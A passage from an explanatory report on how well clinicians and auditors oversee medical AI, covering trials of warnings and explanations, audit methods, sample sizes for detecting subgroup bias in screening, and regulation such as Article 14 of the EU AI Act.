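It is less certain that the reminder of responsibility caused the gain. According to the trial's protocol, the dynamic group also saw how confident the AI was, which could have helped doctors decide when to accept its advice. Doctors in both the dynamic group and the equal-responsibility group changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, yet accuracy was highest in the dynamic group and lowest in the equal-responsibility group. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the prompt might have helped doctors tell good advice from bad, or it might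 only have made them more willing to accept advice that was mostly good.

The prompt also can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because it appears only when they disagree. Its effect may fade too, since a doctor who sees the same prompt every day for a year may stop reading it. The whole trial session lasted about ten minutes, according to the ISRCTN registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). Liu and Wu filed a plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only after it had finished. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but advised readers to assess the claims carefully. The trial is worth repeating with the AI's confidence shown to every group.

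### Warning that the AI can be wrong

Warnings are easy to add, and they might prompt people to check advice they would otherwise accept. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments, though not on clinicians. The participants were 175 university students in the first experiment and 441 paid online volunteers in the other two. They played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or light ones.

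In the first phase, an AI advised participants on 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60-to-40 split between the two colours. In the second phase, participants judged 25 more pictures without the AI. Errors on pictures with that split in the second phase suggest that people had absorbed the AI's bias.

| Experiment and group | Errors on the AI's weak spot, AI on | Same kind of picture, AI off |
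|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told that 80% of its advice is right | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings seemed to work in the first two experiments. In the first, people told about the AI's errors did clearly better than people told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, and they did not differ significantly from people told about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that stressing the AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy.

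In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, the warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but neither difference was statistically significant. Vicente and Matute rely on a less direct comparison, in which the unwarned group, but not the warned group, did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. This suggests that the warning helped, but doesn't establish that it did.

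In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI reported spotting errors, whether or not they had been warned. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed about a third of its wrong advice on pictures that people without the AI almost always got right. Not knowing that the AI made mistakes therefore can't have been the main problem, and a general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong.

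The warnings at least did not make people noticeably worse on pictures where the AI was right. That may not hold for hard scans, where a nervous clinician has less evidence of her own to help her recognise good advice.

### Showing the AI's reasons

An explanation should let a reviewer examine the AI's reasoning before accepting its conclusion, but the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment helped little or not at all. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

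In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how much its advice raised or lowered their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
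| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both cases, but they still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, a written explanation would do worse than a prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

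In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says experts can check an explanation against what they know, while others may treat it as part of the evidence.

That may be true, but the experiment only weakly supports it. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few right answers for wrong advice to change. A group of 320 medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is a better sign that expertise protects people.

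Written explanations were also the least helpful kind for physicians. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone. The gain with written explanations was about 8 points smaller, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points smaller to 4 points larger. Specialists may benefit more from a well-designed explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with explanations and 79.9% with AI support alone, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

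Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both physicians and lay people. The case for judging first rests mainly on the results when the AI was wrong and on the number of "deferential" participants, who were right only on images where the AI was right. With written explanations, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points.

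This definition also counts as deferential people who would have got the AI's difficult cases wrong by themselves. That partly explains why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues take this lower accuracy as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

The AI's help may also have reduced physicians' bias related to patients' skin tone. Physicians were 4.6 percentage points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin without the AI, and 2.9 points more accurate with it, but this change is too small to be sure that the bias shrank. The researchers had trained the AI to perform about equally well on both skin tones. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a tool with only 47% accuracy widened the gap between skin tones in physicians' diagnoses.

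### Better than the AI, or no worse than the doctor alone?

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Under the first, the clinician and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do no worse than the clinician alone. The table applies both standards to the remedies above. The figures for warnings combine the error rates for all the pictures in the AI-assisted phase of the third experiment.

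| Remedy | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Beats the AI? | At least matches the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, last ten heart sounds | 0% | above 58% | 52% | Yes | No |
| Judging first, Everett's written cases | 87% | 75% | 82% | No | Yes |
| General warning, lay people | 83% | 97% | 94% | Yes | No |
| Explanations or bare prediction, lay people | 83% | 70% | 76% | No | Yes |
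| Explanations or bare prediction, physicians | 79% | 12% | 33% | No | Yes |

Every row meets one standard and fails the other, although in Everett's trial the shortfall against the AI could be due to chance. A reviewer who follows some of the AI's advice and ignores the rest tends to end up between its accuracy and her own. She then beats the AI if she started out better than it, and improves on her own work if she started out worse. The pattern therefore reflects who was better at the task more than it reflects the effect of the remedy. To meet both standards, she would have to be much better at recognising which advice is wrong.

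The responsibility trial is harder to interpret because its main comparisons were between groups that all had the AI. The dynamic prompt was better than no prompt, but GPT-5.2 alone may well have scored above 71.7%. Everett and colleagues note that the much older GPT-4 already came close to expert level on the American licensing exam.

When a hospital is deciding whether to introduce an AI system, the second standard matters most, because patients shouldn't get worse care than before. If the hospital already has an accurate system and pays clinicians to check its output, the first standard shows whether the checking improves accuracy.

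A doctor on a shift can't apply either standard to herself, because she rarely knows how accurate she would have been alone or how accurate the AI is that week. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to spot a malfunction, using tools that track changes in how common a finding is or in results for groups of patients. Having the doctor judge first could help them even if it doesn't help her. In the earlier example, where the physician is right 75% of the time, a hospital that stored her first answers would see her disagreements with the AI rise from 27% of cases to 75% as the system failed.

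## Can audits by people find the bias that single decisions hide?

Audits can find bias that single decisions hide, but usually only if they cover thousands of patients and check decisions against something other than a colleague's opinion. If a clinician clears a Black woman's mammogram and she turns out to have cancer, nobody can tell from her case alone whether he would have called back a white woman with the same mammogram. A difference in how he treats the two groups would show up only across many women.

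People carry out four main kinds of audit on AI-assisted decisions:

| Audit | What the auditors examine | What they can find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A sample of colleagues' past reports | Individual mistakes and inconsistent habits | Mistakes that the reviewer would also make |
| Comparison of patient groups | Accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity and so on | A group for whom the AI or the clinicians do worse | Gaps in small groups, and disease that nobody confirmed |
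| Review of override logs | Cases where clinicians departed from the AI's advice | Changes in how much clinicians rely on the AI | Errors that the clinician and the AI share |
| Panel testing | Answers to questions meant to provoke harmful ones | Harmful assumptions in a chatbot's answers | Harms that nobody on the panel recognises |

### Reviewing colleagues' reports

Many radiology practices use RADPEER, a system in which a radiologist reviews a colleague's report and scores it from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means agreement, and a 3 or 4 typically leads to further review.

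Reviewers often disagree about these scores. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialist radiologists scored the same 25 cases from a practice's file of discrepancies. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.11 for the scores and 0.20 for whether a case scored high enough for further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists did not all agree that there was a discrepancy.

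Reviewers probably agree more in daily use. The sample contained no ordinary reports, which most reviewers would have found easy to score, and one dissenter among 21 reviewers is enough to break unanimity. But reviewers' habits also differ in practice. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites an institution where the share of cases scored 2 ranged from 0% to 7.3% for individual radiologists. A radiologist's record may therefore depend partly on who reviewed her work.

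This noise matters more when judging one radiologist than when comparing groups of patients. If strict and lenient reviewers each see a random mix of patients, their differences largely average out over thousands of reports.

Reviewers also find fewer problems when they can see the original report. *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (Guérin, Jamali et al., 2015) cites a meta-analysis in which reviewers found major discrepancies in 2.0% of cases when they saw the original report and 12.1% when they did not. The second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 29.4%), and the studies may have differed in other ways.

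At a hospital in Montreal, Guérin and colleagues put head scans from 119 outpatients back into the next day's work as if they were new. A second neuroradiologist read them without seeing the first report or knowing which scans were part of the study. In 15.1% of cases, the two reports contradicted each other on an important finding or one of them left it out. The team had expected about 5%, based on earlier peer reviews. Most of the discrepancies made no difference to the patient's treatment, but the radiologists were surprised by how common they were.

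A hospital could use the same method to check AI-assisted reports, as long as the second reader saw neither the first report nor the AI's output. This would reveal inconsistent readings, but it would miss any sign that both readers overlooked. To find a bias that readers share, auditors need evidence that doesn't come from them, such as a later cancer diagnosis.

Peer review can also make staff defensive if they expect it to lead to blame. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page announces a successor, RADPEER QI, that adds teaching cases and meetings where colleagues learn from them. These additions may make radiologists more willing to report mistakes, but they do not by themselves make the scores more reliable.

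### Auditing the AI system

Peer reviewers start from a clinician's report, while Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, start from the AI system and the job it does in the hospital. Their audit has five steps:

1. *Scoping.* The auditors write down what the system is for, who will use it and how it should help patients. They also define the failures that would be unacceptable.
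2. *Mapping.* They trace how a patient reaches the system and what happens after its output, then list what could go wrong. They rank each risk by how serious it is and how often it might occur.
3. *Collecting documents and data.* They gather descriptions of the training data, earlier test results, recent cases and, if possible, access to the system itself.
4. *Testing.* They look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients and try to make the system fail.
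5. *Reflection.* They decide whether the hospital should keep using the system, restrict it or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the steps with an audit of software that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out an optional score for how easily staff would notice each failure, because most of the failures were hard to detect in normal work.

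The software was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. When the auditors looked through its errors, they saw many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. They labelled all such patients in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. Nobody would have found this by comparing men with women or young with old, because the data originally had no label for abnormal bones.

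The team recommended further monitoring and, if the problem was confirmed, excluding patients with deformed hips from the software's intended use. Excluding them would avoid false alarms, but Liu and colleagues warn that excluding groups can create a two-tier service, with worse care for some patients.

An audit can also show that a system has learned from what clinicians did instead of from the disease. One model for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a chest drain but 0.77 for those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so the model was better at finding patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. Its overall AUC of 0.87 did not show how much worse it performed on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

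To find patient groups in which a model may do badly, auditors can think about how clinicians work or search the data. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes a way to search for such groups without defining them in advance. Someone still has to check whether any pattern the search finds holds in new patients and what caused it.

Few systems get this much scrutiny before hospitals buy them. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 34 of the AI devices that American regulators had cleared by December 5, 2025 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

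### How many patients does an audit need?

Suppose an AI-assisted service catches 80% of cancers in one group of women and 70% in another. Auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of women with cancer they need in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. For sensitivities of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 women with cancer per group. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, each group needs about 36,000 women. Detecting a 5-point gap (80% and 75%) would take about 1,090 women with cancer in each group, out of about 136,000 screened.

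A smaller audit, with only 50 cancers per group, would have about a 21% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. The auditors would probably report no significant difference between the groups, and a hospital might wrongly take this to mean that the service was fair.

Even large studies have this problem. Warren and colleagues studied 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer. When they grouped the women by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, deprivation and X-ray machine, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. The study included 4,104 Black women, about a ninth of the 36,000 in the example. The comparison is not exact, because they compared two ways of reading the same women's mammograms, which takes fewer women than comparing two separate groups.

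They saw no notable differences across the subgroups, but for women imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers (95% confidence interval 14.3 points lower to no difference). A plausible reason is that Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the AI's training images but make up 16% of the machines in the national programme. However, the sensitivity estimate is based on only 35 cancers.

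The other group was women with no recorded ethnicity, for whom sensitivity was 6.0 points lower with AI (95% confidence interval 12.7 lower to 0.6 higher). If this difference is real, auditors can't tell which ethnic groups it affects. Recording ethnicity more completely might help this audit more than another statistical test would.

Even a large study may include too few women from a small group to show whether the AI performs worse for them. Kelly and colleagues studied 115,973 women, of whom 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity. In that group, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16.0 points lower to no difference, so the data are compatible with a serious problem or with none. Warren and colleagues suggest adding datasets that deliberately include more women from small groups.

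Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 29 comparisons at the 5% level, auditors should expect one or two significant differences even if no real differences exist. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as tentative findings to check in a larger sample.

### An audit planned around ethnic groups

One recent audit was large enough to compare ethnic groups properly. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems for detecting eye damage from diabetes. They calculated in advance that they needed about 200,000 screening visits to measure sensitivity for the most serious damage with similar precision in white, Black and South Asian patients. They used two years of visits to a diverse programme in north-east London, and none of the companies had trained its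 system on these images.

The eight systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most serious damage. Each system's sensitivity for severe disease typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, though differences by age were somewhat larger. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems showed no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation.

That conclusion is less secure for milder damage that still needs a referral. These are the shares of all referable cases that three of the systems caught, leaving out images that were too poor to grade:

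| System | White patients | Black patients | South Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% |

Most of the variation came from patients with mild retinopathy and damage near the centre of the retina. Missing these cases is less dangerous than missing severe disease, but a 7-point gap would matter to a service choosing between these systems. Seventeen of the 25 invited companies did not take part, so the results may not be typical of the market.

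The audit also examined the human graders. In two London programmes, first graders correctly referred 96.4% of patients with the most serious active disease, with little difference between ethnic groups. But they referred only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over, compared with 99.4% of those under 30. Cataracts, which make the retina harder to see, could explain much of this gap. Without figures for the human graders, a service might blame an AI system for doing worse in older patients when human graders do worse too. Liu and colleagues note that few clinical services outside British eye and breast screening routinely measure how accurate their human readers are.

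### How auditors inherit the bias they are looking for

Auditors usually rely on earlier clinicians' diagnoses to determine who was ill. Suppose two groups each include 100 women with cancer, and readers catch 80 cancers in the first group and 60 in the second. If the records include only the cancers that readers caught, sensitivity appears to be 100% in both groups. The audit counts the other 20 women with cancer in the first group and 40 in the second as healthy and correctly cleared.

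Kelly and colleagues show that an AI's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cases are counted. Google's AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when they followed the women for 39 months and included cancers that appeared later. The higher figure leaves out the cancers that human readers did not find. The lower figure isn't necessarily the true sensitivity either, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible in the original images.

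Long follow-up can introduce a bias of its own, because some patients don't come back. Warren and colleagues replaced women under 68 who had a normal mammogram but no later screen with women who had returned. The later screen gave better evidence that the replacements were healthy. They were matched by age, screening outcome and whether it was a first screen, but not by ethnicity or deprivation. If women who miss appointments differ in ways that affect the AI or the readers, the audit would be less likely to show those effects.

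The eye-screening audit used the final human grade as its reference standard. A more senior grader checked every image in which the first grader saw disease, but only 10% of those in which the first grader saw none. If first graders recorded 1,000 patients with disease as healthy, about 900 would get no second check. If an AI system correctly flagged those 900, the audit would count them as false alarms. If graders missed disease more often in one ethnic group, the AI would seem to raise more false alarms in that group.

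The graders could also see patients' sociodemographic details. If they expected more disease in some patients and graded borderline images accordingly, an AI that treated everyone alike would score lower because it disagreed with them. Rudnicka and colleagues do not report that this happened. To check, a service could ask people who see neither the patient's details nor the earlier grade to regrade a random sample of images from every group.

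Auditors can also be subject to hindsight bias. An auditor who knows that a patient later developed cancer may find a shadow on an old image obvious, although it was ambiguous at the time, and this makes the original reader look careless. One remedy is to mix images from patients who later had cancer with images from patients who did not, and hide the outcomes from the auditor.

An auditor who sees the AI's answer may be drawn towards it, as the original clinician may have been. Auditors can record their own judgement first, then look at the AI's output to work out how an error happened.

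### What override logs can show

Hospitals can easily collect override logs because the software can record each time a clinician departs from its advice. A sudden rise in overrides may mean that the AI has started to fail, and a steady fall may mean that clinicians have stopped checking it. However, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that existing monitoring methods are better at detecting changes than explaining them. The cause could be the data, a new scanner, other software or the people using the system.

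Kelly and colleagues report that Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on an older model. If a hospital replaced its machines, readers might start to override the AI more often even though their own judgement had not changed. Recall rates in the same study also varied a lot from week to week, so it could take months to distinguish a real shift from chance.

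Differences in override rates between patient groups are also hard to interpret. The AI system Retmarker flagged 32.5% of white patients who did not need a referral, but only 19.4% of South Asian patients who did not need one. Graders who correctly dismissed all these false alarms would override the AI far more often for white patients, and an auditor who looked only at the log might accuse them of bias. The auditor also needs later results that show whether the grader or the AI was right.

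Even a detailed log does not show which patients the AI and the clinician both wrongly cleared. Auditors could find some of these patients by checking a random sample of cases in which the two agreed. If the disease is rare, though, the sample would have to be very large.

### Panels that probe for harmful answers

A chatbot's answers are harder to audit because many questions have no single right answer. Developers can instead ask a panel to read the answers and look for harm. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) did this in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models*, with answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. They also compiled seven sets of questions, many of them designed to provoke biased answers.

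Some of the questions came in pairs that differed in details such as the patient's identity. Pairing helps reveal bias because an answer can look reasonable until the reader sees that a different patient got better advice. Reading the two answers together is like comparing groups on a small scale, and it requires no database of outcomes.

The raters were physicians, health equity experts and members of the public, and the groups found different problems. Health equity experts generally reported bias more often than physicians did. They may have recognised harms that physicians missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard. No objective test can settle which verdicts were right, so the written reasons for each verdict matter more than the totals.

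A panel made up only of physicians could therefore approve an answer that reflects an assumption they all share. For example, advice to see a specialist this week may look fine to a doctor but be useless to a patient who can't afford the visit. Adding a patient or an equity expert may help more than adding another physician because, as in a vote, a group is more accurate when its members' errors are independent.

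Panels are better at finding harmful answers than at measuring how common they are. Questions written to provoke bias are not a random sample of what patients ask, so if 10% of the answers to them are harmful, the rate in everyday use could be much higher or lower.

### When human oversight becomes an excuse

When an audit finds a fault, a hospital may keep the system and have a person check its output. Liu and colleagues include extra human oversight among the possible remedies. Ben Green (2022) criticises such arrangements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviews 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make a flawed system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. That person may then get the blame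 when something goes wrong.

The first step is too strong for some medical tasks. In Warren and colleagues' study, the arbitrators rightly dismissed most of the AI's false alarms. But these were individual errors, and a bias against a group may not look like an error in any one case.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), supports Green on this point. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender but were still affected by the professionals' own biases. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

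This evidence is not clinical, and doctors have different duties to their patients than a bank has to its applicants. But a doctor who sees one patient at a time has the same difficulty noticing a pattern. The experiment suggests that correcting the AI before people use it may reduce bias more than asking them to correct it case by case.

Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review. Another objection to his argument is that without a human check, patients would face the same flawed system with nobody to intervene, but he doesn't propose simply removing the human. To show that oversight works, a hospital would need to test clinicians and the AI together, including on cases where the AI is wrong. The small number of registered trials suggests that most hospitals could not yet produce such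 evidence for the systems they use.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

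Awareness may not be enough. In one of the experiments with lay people described earlier, most participants noticed that the AI made errors but still followed about a third of its wrong advice. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. It requires two people to separately verify a match in some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but has no such rule for medical AI.

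Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin on August 2, 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

In the United States, the law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, treats automation bias as a particular concern in urgent decisions, when a clinician may not have time for that review even if the software displays all its reasons.
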